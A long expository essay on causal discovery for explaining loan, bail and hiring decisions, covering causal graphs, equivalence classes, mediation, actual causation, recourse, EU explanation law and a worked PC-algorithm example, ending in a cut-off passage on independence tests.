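# Causal Discovery on Decision Data: The Assumptions Needed to Explain a Decision

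## Causal graphs and decision data

Causal discovery is the use of algorithms to infer from a table of data which variables cause others. The usual way to find this out is an experiment that changes one variable and holds the rest fixed, but a bank cannot randomly assign incomes or group memberships to see how its loan officers react. It does have records of past applications, from which a causal discovery algorithm can produce a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Researchers have run such algorithms on records of loans, bail and hiring, hoping to learn why the decisions came out as they did. How far the arrows explain the decisions depends on assumptions about how the records were produced, and most of the difficulty is in those assumptions.

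The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field of causal modelling to the 1920s, and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright. The idea that a computer could find the arrows in a causal graph is much younger. Its best-known statement is *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a 1993 book by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, three philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University. They were objecting to the view, which they trace to the statistician Ronald Fisher, that statistics can do little for causal questions without randomised trials. They credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with supplying the general link between causal structure and statistical independence that had been missing. In a later essay, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues also credit Pearl and collaborators with the full theory of how to predict the effects of an intervention from a graph.

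### What the last column holds

A decision dataset has one row per person or case. In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, Chiappa and Isaac (2019) describe each row as a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, other observations, and an outcome. In their college example, the columns are gender, qualifications, choice of department, and whether the college admitted the applicant. The last column, called the "target" in machine learning, needs some care because it can hold quite different things.

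In the college example it holds a human decision. It could also hold an algorithm's output, such as a credit score, or a later outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. A single bail case can produce all three. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that Broward County in Florida used, turned a 137-point intake assessment, together with facts such as age and prior arrests, into a score from 1 to 10. Court officials saw the score as low, medium or high risk. A judge then decided whether to release the defendant, and the later outcome was whether the police arrested that person again in the following years.

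The size of the gap between groups differs across the columns. In the figures that Chiappa and Isaac reproduce, 58% of black defendants and 33% of white defendants received a medium or high score, while the recorded rates of reoffending were 52% and 39%. The columns also have different causes. Arrows into the score column concern the COMPAS software, arrows into the judge's column concern the judge, and arrows into the rearrest column concern both defendants and the police. Chiappa and Isaac stress that patrols concentrate on a small number of neighbourhoods and that an arrest is only a stand-in for an offence. An arrow from race to rearrest therefore does not show how the judge or COMPAS treats race.

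### A causal graph for loan approval

A small example will serve from here on. Group membership *G* affects income *I*. Income and existing debt *D* affect loan approval *A*. Debt, by assumption, has nothing to do with group or income. (That is unrealistic, but it keeps the example small.) The causal graph is

*G* → *I* → *A* ← *D*

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another when the first is a direct cause of the second. The arrows cannot form a loop, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. As Spirtes and colleagues define it, whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are included. Here, group affects approval only through income. Without the income column, group becomes a direct cause of approval, even though nothing at the bank has changed.

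Leaving out an arrow is as much a claim about the bank as drawing one. The graph has no arrow from *G* to *A*, which means that two applicants with the same income and debt have the same chance of a loan, whatever their group.

A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable, giving its value from its direct causes and a noise term *U* that stands for everything left out:

- *G* = *U*₁
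- *D* = *U*₂
- *I* = *f*(*G*, *U*₃)
- *A* = *h*(*I*, *D*, *U*₄)

The noise terms are independent of one another. Each equation is an assignment with the effect on the left, and rearranging it can destroy its causal meaning. Spirtes and colleagues give the example of a device whose output voltage is the sum of two input voltages. One input therefore equals the output minus the other input, but the output does not cause that input.

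The graph alone contains less information than the equations. It is the same whether the bank adds up points for income and debt or requires both a high income and a low debt, but the difference matters to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 500 in each of two groups. In group 1, 60% have a high income; in group 2, 40% do. In both groups, 40% of applicants have low debt, whatever their income. The bank approves a loan if and only if income is high and debt is low, so it approves 120 applicants from group 1 (24%) and 80 from group 2 (16%). The probabilities for income, debt and approval are the ones Spirtes and colleagues use for an AND gate, a circuit element whose output carries current only when both inputs do.

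### Seeing and setting

If an auditor pulls out the approved applications, all 200 show a high income. If the board instead orders the bank to approve everybody, only half of the approved applicants have a high income, because approving a loan does not change the income on the form. In the notation of Pearl's *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of *Causality*, observation gives P(*I* = high | *A* = approved) = 1, and intervention gives P(*I* = high | do(*A* = approved)) = 0.5.

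On the graph, an intervention removes every arrow into the variable that somebody sets, puts a constant in place of its equation, and leaves all the other equations alone. Without the intervention, the probability of any combination of values is the product

P(*g*) · P(*i* | *g*) · P(*d*) · P(*a* | *i*, *d*)

with one factor per variable. The board's order deletes the last factor and keeps the rest. This only works if the mechanisms are separate enough that changing one leaves the others as they were, which is itself an assumption about the bank and its customers.

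In the loan example, seeing and setting agree for the effect of income on approval, because group influences income but affects approval only through income. They differ when something that influences the first variable also affects the second by another route. In Chiappa and Isaac's example of exercise and heart health, age influences both, so the difference in health between people who exercise a lot and people who exercise little is partly due to age, and it overstates or understates what more exercise would do for anyone. A table of observations, however large, does not contain the answer to the interventional question. Pearl makes the stronger claim that even the complete joint distribution, which no finite table supplies, would not be enough without causal assumptions.

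### Chains, forks and colliders

An algorithm can learn mostly patterns of conditional independence from observations alone. Two variables are independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. The bank approves 24% of one group and 16% of the other, so group and approval are dependent. But in both groups it approves 40% of high-income applicants and no low-income applicants, so group and approval are independent given income.

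In a *chain* such as *G* → *I* → *A*, the two ends are dependent, but holding the middle variable fixed removes the dependence. The same is true of a *fork*, such as exercise ← age → heart health. If exercise had no effect on the heart, exercise and heart health would still be associated in the whole population, but not among people of the same age.

A *collider* is a variable into which two arrows of a path point, and it does the reverse. Income and debt are independent among all applicants, and become dependent once the analyst looks only at applicants who got the same decision:

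| Applicants | Low debt | High debt | Share with low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, high income | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| All, low income | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Refused, high income | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| Refused, low income | 200 | 300 | 40% |

If the bank refused someone with a high income, that person must have had high debt, because the bank had no other reason to refuse. Income and debt are dependent here only because we sorted people by a common effect, the bank's decision, and not because income affects debt. In Pearl's example, a graduate school admits people with either high grades or unusual musical talent, so grades and talent are negatively correlated among its students even if they are unrelated in the general population.

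Colliders are why controlling for more columns is not always safer. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy model of Hollywood in which talent and friendliness are independent and celebrity is their sum plus noise. A regression of talent on friendliness correctly gives a coefficient of zero. Adding celebrity as a control changes the coefficient to −1/2 when all the random terms have equal variance. An analyst who regressed debt on income and controlled for the loan decision would make the same mistake.

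The general rule for reading independencies off a graph has the name *d-separation* (the d is for "directional"). A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables *Z* blocks a path in either of these cases:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in *Z*;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in *Z*.

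If *Z* blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given *Z* in every distribution the graph can generate. If some path stays open, they are dependent given *Z* in almost every such distribution. Conditioning on a variable downstream of a collider can also open a path. For example, sorting applicants by whether they have a repayment schedule would link income and debt, just as sorting them by approval does, because only approved applicants get a schedule.

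The rule implies that, in the loan graph, debt is independent of group and of income, and group is independent of approval given income. When approval is held fixed, debt depends on income, and it also depends on group unless income is held fixed too.

### Graphs that independence cannot tell apart

For the group, income and approval columns alone, a chain and a fork can produce exactly the same tables. The chain *G* → *I* → *A* draws group first, then income given group, then approval given income. The fork *G* ← *I* → *A* draws income first, then group and approval given income. Both P(*g*) · P(*i* | *g*) and P(*i*) · P(*g* | *i*) equal P(*g*, *i*), so the fork can produce any table that the chain can, with suitable probabilities. In the example, the fork gives exactly the same counts if half the applicants have a high income, and 60% of those and 40% of the others are in group 1. By the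 same algebra, the backwards chain *G* ← *I* ← *A*, in which getting a loan raises income and income determines group, can also produce these tables.

The collider *G* → *I* ← *A* is the odd one out, because it makes group and approval independent, which they are not.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, turned this into a general criterion. Two graphs imply the same independencies if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two causes have no link between them. Graphs that match in both respects form a *Markov equivalence class*. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes this class as the set of all causal structures that can generate the distribution. A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents the whole class by keeping the arrowheads on which every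 member agrees and showing the other links as plain lines. Many discovery algorithms return a CPDAG, whether they search by testing independencies or by scoring whole graphs for fit.

Now put debt back in. Income and debt are independent overall and dependent given approval, and only a collider at *A* does that. So the arrows *I* → *A* and *D* → *A* are fixed, and the backwards chain is out. The link between group and income can still point either way without creating or destroying a v-structure. The class therefore has two members, and its drawing is

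*G* — *I* → *A* ← *D*

The direction of the income arrow came from the debt column. An analyst who had left that column out would have had no statistical grounds for saying that income influences approval rather than the reverse.

The undirected link also matters because the two graphs imply different results for interventions. Suppose a policy gives every applicant a high income. Half the applicants still belong to group 1 afterwards if group affects income, but 60% do if income affects group. Here the choice is obvious, but only because we know what the columns mean, and a pay rise does not change anyone's ethnicity. It would not be obvious if the column were "neighbourhood" instead of "group", since people with more money move, and where people live affects what jobs they can get. As Pearl notes, choosing between equivalent graphs takes an experiment or information about time order.

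Some equivalence classes leave much more open than others. If the bank also discriminated directly, so that there was an arrow from *G* to *A*, and nobody had recorded debt, the three remaining variables would all be linked to one another, with no independencies among them. Chernozhukov and colleagues analyse a triangle of this kind and find that all six orderings of the variables fit any data, so the graph has no testable implications. They also show an eight-variable graph in which only two links stay undirected. Data on more variables can therefore help if the extra variables add independencies.

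### From independencies to arrows

All of this concerns what a known graph implies about data. Discovery runs the other way, from data to graph, and the return trip needs some assumptions. Hasan, Hossain and Gani (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data*, list these among the common ones, alongside the absence of loops:

- The **causal Markov condition**: given its direct causes, each variable is independent of every variable that it does not affect.
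- **Faithfulness**: the data-generating distribution contains no independencies beyond those that follow from the structure of the causal graph.
- **Causal sufficiency**: every common cause of two or more recorded variables is itself on record, or else has the same value for everybody.

The Markov condition justifies looking for some causal connection behind the bank's 24% and 16%, rather than treating the gap as having no explanation. Faithfulness lets the analyst infer from "group and approval are independent given income" that "there is no arrow from group to approval", which is the conclusion a bank accused of discrimination would most want to reach. Causal sufficiency rules out the possibility that income and approval are associated only because of an unrecorded common cause, such as the applicant's job.

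## What an explanation of a decision requires

How serious a failed assumption is depends on what the analyst wants to claim about the decision. Some failed assumptions would undermine the claim "this applicant would have got the loan with a higher income" but not the claim "income matters to this bank". Testing the assumptions therefore requires a standard for what counts as an explanation.

### Woodward's account

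On the account of the philosopher James Woodward, a cause explains a result if intervening on the cause would change the result. Woodward (2000) describes explanatory relationships as ones that somebody could in principle use for manipulation and control. "In principle" means that nobody has to be able to carry out the manipulation, as long as the relationship correctly describes what would happen if somebody did. (Whether that stretches to interventions on race is a dispute of its own.)

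The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* breaks such an explanation into parts. The first is a true causal generalisation, which in the loan example is "the bank approves if and only if income is high and debt is low". The second is the actual conditions, such as an applicant's high income and high debt, which together with the generalisation imply a refusal. The generalisation must also give the right decision under other conditions, so that it answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

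A factor explains an outcome only if changing the factor would change the outcome, so even a pattern without exceptions may not explain anything. Men who take birth control pills never become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this because these men would not become pregnant without them either. Likewise, everyone with a repayment schedule has an approved loan, but sending someone a schedule would not get their loan approved.

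The generalisation can explain a decision even if it holds only within a limited range. Hooke's law fails when a spring is stretched too far, but it still explains the spring's behaviour below that point. The bank's rule might hold when one applicant gets a pay rise but fail when everyone does, because the bank would then move its threshold.

A good deal hangs on the word "intervening". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions, which come from Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock. For an intervention on income, with approval as the result of interest, they are:

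- The intervention alone fixes the applicant's income, whatever would otherwise have determined it.
- It does not affect approval by a route that bypasses income. A promotion fails this if the employer also writes the bank a friendly letter.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects approval by a route that bypasses income. A charity that tops up incomes only for people with low debt fails this.
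- It leaves the other causes of approval, such as debt, at the values they had, apart from any that lie between income and approval.

One objection is that the account seems circular, because all four conditions are about causes. The reply in the encyclopedia is that the conditions concern what causes the intervention and what else affects approval, and none of them mentions whether income affects approval. An experimenter can therefore know that the conditions hold before knowing the answer, and can learn the answer from the experiment. I think this reply succeeds, but it means accepting that no causal conclusion follows from wholly non-causal premises. A discovery algorithm that receives only a table therefore also needs causal assumptions to reach a causal conclusion.

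Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, applies the account to decision systems. A system is opaque to people to the extent that they cannot grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. An applicant who learns that they were rejected because of weak references knows to expect more rejections and knows what to fix. This explanation can hold even if the word "references" does not appear in the code, provided that changing the references changes the outcome. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also looks for the factors that made a difference to a decision, but doubts anyone can extract them from many automated systems and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead.

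A causal statement can pass Woodward's test without being useful. Vaassen's example is "your submitting an application caused you to get a rejection letter", which is true but unhelpful. Whether a statement is useful depends on the question. People ask which factors drive a bank's decisions in general, why two groups fare differently, and why the bank refused one particular applicant. Each of these questions takes more causal knowledge to answer than the one before.

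### Which factors drive the decisions

A causal graph is enough to answer this question. In the loan graph, *G* → *I* → *A* ← *D*, income and debt are direct causes of approval because changing either one can change the decision while separate interventions hold every other variable fixed. Group is an indirect cause, since changing it affects the chance of approval only through income.

An analyst with only the data, and therefore only the CPDAG, can still name income and debt as factors in the approval, because both members of the equivalence class contain arrows from them to approval. The role of group remains undetermined, because group influences income in one member and nothing in the other.

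A formula that predicts the decisions well is no substitute for the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with three variables, which could be education *X*, income *Y* and a credit score *Z*:

- *Y* = *aX* + *U*
- *Z* = *bX* + *cY* + *V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *Z* = (*b* + *ac*)*X* + *W*, where *W* = *cU* + *V*. The new equation, paired with the first, implies the same correlations among education, income and score. But a pay rise changes the score under the original pair and not under the new one. The only sign of this difference is that the noise terms in the new pair are not independent, because *W* contains *U*. An analyst who rejects the new pair is therefore assuming that noise terms are independent, which the three columns cannot confirm.

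Even the right graph leaves out how much each factor matters and how the factors combine, which only the equations specify.

### Why two groups fare differently

The bank approves 24% of group 1 and 16% of group 2. To explain the gap, an analyst has to divide it into the part that runs through income and the part that does not. Call the reference group *r* (here group 1) and the comparison group *c* (group 2). The total effect is

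TE = P(*A* = 1 | do(*G* = *c*)) − P(*A* = 1 | do(*G* = *r*))

A *controlled* direct effect compares the groups after an intervention has given everybody the same income. It can differ from one income level to the next, and as Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, points out, it has no indirect counterpart, since holding income fixed shuts the indirect path. Pearl therefore also defines *natural* effects. The natural direct effect changes the group but lets each applicant keep the income they would have had in the reference group. The natural indirect effect keeps the group and changes income to what it would have been in the comparison group. If no hidden common causes interfere, both reduce to sums over income levels:

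NDE = Σᵢ [P(*A* = 1 | *c*, *i*) − P(*A* = 1 | *r*, *i*)] · P(*i* | *r*)

NIE = Σᵢ P(*A* = 1 | *r*, *i*) · [P(*i* | *c*) − P(*i* | *r*)]

The direct effect weights each income level by how common it is in the reference group.

For the bank in the example, the direct effect is zero, because the bank treats people with equal incomes equally. The indirect effect is 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.6), or −8 percentage points, which is the whole gap.

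Suppose a second bank has the same applicants but rejects a random half of the group 2 applicants with high income and low debt.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group 1 | 24% | 24% |
| Approval rate, group 2 | 16% | 8% |
| Total effect (points) | −8 | −16 |
| Natural direct effect (points) | 0 | −12 |
| Natural indirect effect (points) | −8 | −8 |

At the second bank the direct and indirect effects add up to −20, but the total effect is −16. The two disadvantages overlap, because an applicant whose income is too low would be refused anyway, so discrimination cannot reduce their chance of approval. By Pearl's theorem, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change, from group 2 to group 1. That reverse effect uses group 2's incomes as weights and comes to (0.4 − 0.2) × 0.4, or 8 points, so the total is −8 − 8 = −16.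 Two auditors using the same records and the same graph can therefore report 12 and 8 points of direct discrimination and both be correct, so each needs to say whose incomes they used.

The direction of the link between group and income also matters. If income affected group, the second bank's records would imply a total effect of −10 points, all of it direct. The equivalence class contains both graphs, so the analyst has to choose between them on grounds other than the data.

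Dividing the gap does not show which part is unfair. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, imagine an employer suspected of political bias. Applicants' socio-economic status influences both their politics and their chances of being hired, which creates an association that is not an effect of politics. Politics also influences where applicants live and how much community service they do, and the employer considers both. The authors count the direct effect of politics as discrimination in every case. They accept community service as a justification for a disparity, but not home address, which they treat as a proxy. To separate the two, they use a *path-specific effect*, which measures what happens when politics is changed along one chosen path and left unchanged along the others. Calculating it requires the graph,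 but a legal or moral argument is needed to decide which paths are acceptable.

Natural effects need stronger assumptions than the total effect. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) sets out Pearl's four conditions. In the loan example, three of them require the recorded covariates to account for any common causes of group and approval, of income and approval, and of group and income. The fourth requires the decision an applicant would get in group 2 at a given income to be independent of the income the same applicant would have had in group 1. No data can check this directly, because nobody belongs to both groups at once. Even random assignment identifies only the total effect and puts bounds on the natural direct effect, according to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015).

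### Why the bank refused this applicant

Claims about a particular case are claims of *actual causation*. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer" with the claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused David's cancer last year. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, which asks whether the result would have happened but for the supposed cause. Applied to the first bank's 800 refusals, it gives:

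| Refused applicants | Number | But-for cause of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| High income, high debt | 300 | Debt |
| Low income, low debt | 200 | Income |
| Low income, high debt | 300 | Neither one alone |

The test finds no single cause of refusal for 300 people, because either problem was enough on its own. Halpern's example is a forest fire after a lightning strike and an arsonist's match, either of which was enough to burn the forest down.

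Halpern and Pearl's definitions deal with such cases by applying the but-for test in altered circumstances. Their original definition of 2001 and the update of 2005 allow the analyst to suppose that the applicant's debt had been low. Income then decides the matter, so low income counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does high debt. Halpern's 2015 version is stricter. On that version, a set of facts *X* is an actual cause of an outcome if:

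- *X* and the outcome both happened;
- some other setting of *X* would have prevented the outcome, with some set of other variables (possibly none) held at the values they actually had;
- no smaller part of *X* meets these conditions.

The analyst can no longer suppose that the debt was low, so the cause is low income and high debt together, and each is only part of it. This explanation is more useful to the applicant, because someone who is told only "your income was too low" and fixes that will be refused again.

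The verdict changes again if the software checks income first and stops at the first failure. This has the structure of Halpern's best-known example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, but people still say that Suzy broke it. The model needs two more variables, one for failing the income check and one for failing the debt check. The applicant never failed the debt check, because the software never reached it. Hold that fact fixed, suppose a high income, and the refusal disappears. Low income is therefore a cause, and high debt is not even part of one. Yet the two versions of the software produce identical records of income, debt and decisions. (The applicant should still pay down the debt. What caused the last refusal and what would prevent the next one are different questions.)

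Knowing the exact graph would not be enough either. Take the 120 applicants in group 2 with low income and low debt, and ask how many would have got the loan as members of group 1. The answer depends on the equation for income. Give every applicant a noise value *U*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let people in group 1 have a high income when *U* is below 0.6. Here are two possible rules for group 2:

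- Income is high when *U* is below 0.4. One third of group 2's low earners would then have had a high income in group 1, so 40 of the 120 would have got the loan.
- Income is high when *U* is 0.6 or more. Every low earner in group 2 would then have had a high income in group 1, so all 120 would have got the loan.

Both rules give a high income to 40% of group 2. They have the same graph, fit the same records, and predict the same result for any experiment that assigns people to groups. An equivalence class contains less information than any of these, so it cannot determine whether a particular applicant was denied the loan because of group membership.

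Researchers also disagree on the definition. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, then constructs twelve more definitions by combining different notions of sufficiency and necessity. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version, but Beckers recommends a different one. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is right, only that it is useful. The three Halpern–Pearl versions do agree in the easy cases, because they all accept every but-for cause as a cause. These cases make up 500 of the bank's 800 refusals.

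### When causal discovery is needed

An auditor who can run the bank's software has little need for causal discovery. The auditor can learn the whole rule from four test applications, one for each combination of income and debt. Real systems have far more inputs, but the auditor can still change one input, hold the others fixed, and look at the output.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how easily people lose sight of this. They examine SHAP, a software package that divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. It gives each input its Shapley value, which is the average change in the expected output when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. The calculation has to fill in the inputs that are still hidden, either by drawing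 them from cases that resemble the applicant on the revealed inputs or by drawing them from all cases, whatever the revealed inputs are.

Janzing and colleagues give an example in which a formula uses only the first of two inputs, but the two inputs always have the same value, 0 or 1, with equal probability. This is like a bank that uses only income to make decisions in a city where postcode matches income perfectly. For an applicant with the value 1, the output is 1/2 above average. Drawing the unrevealed inputs from similar cases credits income with 1/4 and postcode with 1/4, although the bank ignores postcode. Drawing them from all cases credits income with 1/2 and postcode with nothing. Janzing and colleagues argue that the second answer is correct because drawing from all cases corresponds to intervening on the revealed inputs.

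The argument depends on separating an applicant's true features from the inputs that somebody types into the system. The two normally have the same values, but an auditor can change an input without changing the person's true features. The calculation therefore requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs cause the output. It doesn't require knowing how income and postcode influence each other in the city.

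The same separation limits what the auditor learns. The first bank's software has no field for group, so no test application can reveal an effect of group. The 8-point gap still exists because it arises among the applicants before anyone fills in a form.

Causal discovery becomes relevant when the explanation has to cover such features of the world, or when nobody can query the decider, sometimes because only records exist. Binkyte and colleagues describe *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case about the DNA-matching program TrueAllele, in which experts estimated that reverse engineering the program could take up to eight and a half years. They propose that experts in such disputes run a discovery algorithm on the data and then correct its graph by adding and removing arrows by hand. A court that accepted the corrected graph would be relying on the experts for every arrow they changed and on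 the algorithm's assumptions for the rest.

Human deciders are hard to query for another reason. Researchers can send loan officers fictitious applications that differ in one detail, but this tests new decisions, not the ones on file. Some systems accept queries but have inputs that mean nothing to people. An auditor can easily change a pixel in an image, but an explanation in terms of pixels is of little use. This is one reason Sani and colleagues ran causal discovery on a black-box classifier's outputs together with features that people can name.

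### Changing the form and changing the applicant

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on what people can do to get a different decision. It requires knowledge of the world even when the decision rule is public. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) gives the example of a lender that approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. Varying one input at a time suggests raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000.

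But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, give or take an amount that depends on their circumstances. A rise to $85,000 then also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant needs $10,000 more in salary, rather than the $25,000 calculated by holding the balance fixed. If the extra salary had come with a costly move that drained the balance, $25,000 would have been too little.

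The advice depends on the equation linking salary to savings, which is not part of the lender's software. In a companion paper on imperfect causal knowledge, Karimi and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations. If a discovery algorithm returned the right arrow from salary to savings, the applicant would learn that a raise helps both directly and through savings, but not how large a raise to ask for.

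### Legal duties to explain

European law mostly addresses the individual case. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Taylor notes that lawyers dispute whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and that the phrase is too broad to help much, since "an opaque algorithm decided" is meaningful information of a sort. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the phrase in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone operator that had denied a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula does not suffice. It suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed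 the result, which is close to Woodward's test applied to the system's inputs. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain systems the Act lists as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Neither the court's ruling nor Article 86 requires a causal graph of the applicant's world, so a lender could comply with both and still leave an applicant without workable advice.

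## How constraint-based and score-based search work

In the loan example, a discovery algorithm starts with 1,000 rows and four columns. Constraint-based search tests which variables are independent and discards the graphs that conflict with the results. Score-based search scores whole graphs for fit and simplicity and looks for the one with the highest score. The PC algorithm is the standard example of constraint-based search, and greedy equivalence search (GES) is the standard example of score-based search.

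### The PC algorithm on the loan data

PC is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Under the Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency, two variables have a direct link if and only if no set of the other recorded variables makes them independent (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*). PC therefore starts with every possible link and deletes a link when some set of the other variables makes its two variables independent. The loan data have six possible links: *G*–*I*, *G*–*D*, *G*–*A*, *I*–*D*, *I*–*A* and *D*–*A*.

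1. PC tests each pair with nothing held fixed. The share of applicants with low debt is 40% in both groups and at both income levels, so *G*–*D* and *I*–*D* go. The other four pairs are dependent.
2. PC tests the remaining pairs again, holding one neighbouring variable fixed. Among high-income applicants the bank approves 40% of each group, and among low-income applicants it approves nobody. So *G*–*A* goes, and PC notes that income was what separated the two. The links *G*–*I*, *I*–*A* and *D*–*A* survive.
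3. PC would next hold two neighbours fixed, but no variable has enough neighbours left, so the deletions stop.
4. PC looks for colliders among the chains of two links whose ends have no link between them. In *I*–*A*–*D*, the ends were independent without holding approval fixed, which only a collider allows, so the arrows must be *I* → *A* ← *D*. In *G*–*I*–*A*, PC had to hold income fixed to separate the ends, so income is not a collider.
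5. PC directs any other link for which one direction would create a new collider or a loop. Neither applies to *G*–*I*, which stays undirected.

The last step does more when the file has more columns. Suppose the bank also recorded whether each applicant took up the loan. PC would find that take-up depends on income only through approval. An arrow from take-up to approval would create another collider at approval, so PC would draw the arrow from approval to take-up.

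With the columns in the order *G*, *I*, *D*, *A*, the whole search needs 11 different tests, whereas testing every pair against every subset of the other columns could take 24. PC needs fewer because, in an acyclic graph, if any set separates two variables, the direct causes of one of them also separate them, so PC only has to look for a separating set among their neighbours. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) restates the guarantee that PC returns the CPDAG of a graph over the recorded variables if the distribution is faithful to that graph and every independence test gives the correct answer.

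Deleting *G*–*A* implies that the bank did not discriminate directly, and this deletion depends on a single comparison of approval rates between high-income applicants in the two groups.

### What the undirected link decides

PC has returned the CPDAG derived earlier, *G* — *I* → *A* ← *D*, which leaves the direction of the link between group and income open. If the link runs from group to income, moving people from group 1 to group 2 lowers their approval rate from 24% to 16%. If it runs from income to group, their approval rate stays at 20%. More records in the same proportions would not show which direction is right.

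If people belong to their group before they earn an income, their income cannot cause their group membership. Most discovery software lets an analyst impose such a time order. Glymour and colleagues recommend specifying known influences, and known absences of influence, because this helps some algorithms find more of the true links and fewer false ones. They also suggest checking the algorithm against known relations, which only works for relations the analyst has not imposed.

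Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, use this division of labour in their method. They run eight algorithms and count how many find a link between two variables, whatever its direction. When the algorithms disagree enough, they consult an expert, who may be a person or a language model. The expert can reject a doubtful link or choose the direction of an accepted one, but cannot add a link that too few algorithms found. They set this limit because both people and language models tend to mistake correlation for causation, although language models are quite good at choosing a link's direction.

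### Independence tests and their threshold

In real records, two approval rates are almost never exactly equal. PC therefore runs a statistical test each time it checks for independence and compares the *p*-value with a threshold α. If the *p*-value is below α, PC treats the variables as dependent and keeps the link for now. Otherwise it deletes the link.

The second bank turns away half of the group 2 applicants with high income and low debt. If the auditor has only 200 of its records, in the same proportions as before, the high-income applicants include 60 in group 1, of whom the bank approved 24, and 40 in group 2, of whom it approved 8. A chi-squared test gives *p* = 0.036, so PC keeps the link between group and approval at α = 0.05 but deletes it at α = 0.01, and the graph then shows no direct discrimination.

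PC also does not restore a link once it has deleted it. If the auditor holds debt fixed as well, the groups differ sharply. Among applicants with high income and low debt, the bank approved all 24 in group 1 but only 8 of the 16 in group 2. At α = 0.01, PC never makes this comparison because it has already removed the link.

A small α makes PC more likely to delete links. That is not cautious for an auditor looking for discrimination, because a missing link is itself a finding. In a drug trial, a small α is cautious because it protects against announcing an effect that does not exist. Colombo and Maathuis describe α as a tuning parameter, with smaller values tending to give sparser graphs. Because one run uses α for many tests, it is not the error rate of the finished graph. According to Glymour and colleagues, there is no consensus on how to choose it.

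When tests can be wrong, the order of the columns also affects PC's result, because an early mistake changes which tests PC runs next. Colombo and Maathuis shuffled the columns of a yeast dataset with 5,361 genes and only 63 organisms, and ran PC on 25 random orders. Each run returned about 5,000 links. About 1,500 links appeared in all 25 runs, and about 2,000 appeared in half the runs or fewer. The problem is minor when there are few variables, as in most loan files. Colombo and Maathuis's variant, PC-stable, makes the links independent of column order by waiting until the end of each round to update the lists of neighbours.

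The right test depends on the kind of data. For categorical data, tests such as chi-squared and G² compare the observed counts with those expected under independence. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) variables, the usual test is Fisher's *z*-test of partial correlation, the correlation that remains after adjusting linearly for the variables held fixed. Kernel and distance-based tests also detect nonlinear dependence.

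A correlation test on non-Gaussian data changes the assumption behind the graph. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give this example, with independent noise terms of equal variance:

- *X*₁ = *N*₁
- *X*₂ = *X*₁ + *N*₂
- *X*₃ = 2*X*₁ − *X*₂ + *N*₃

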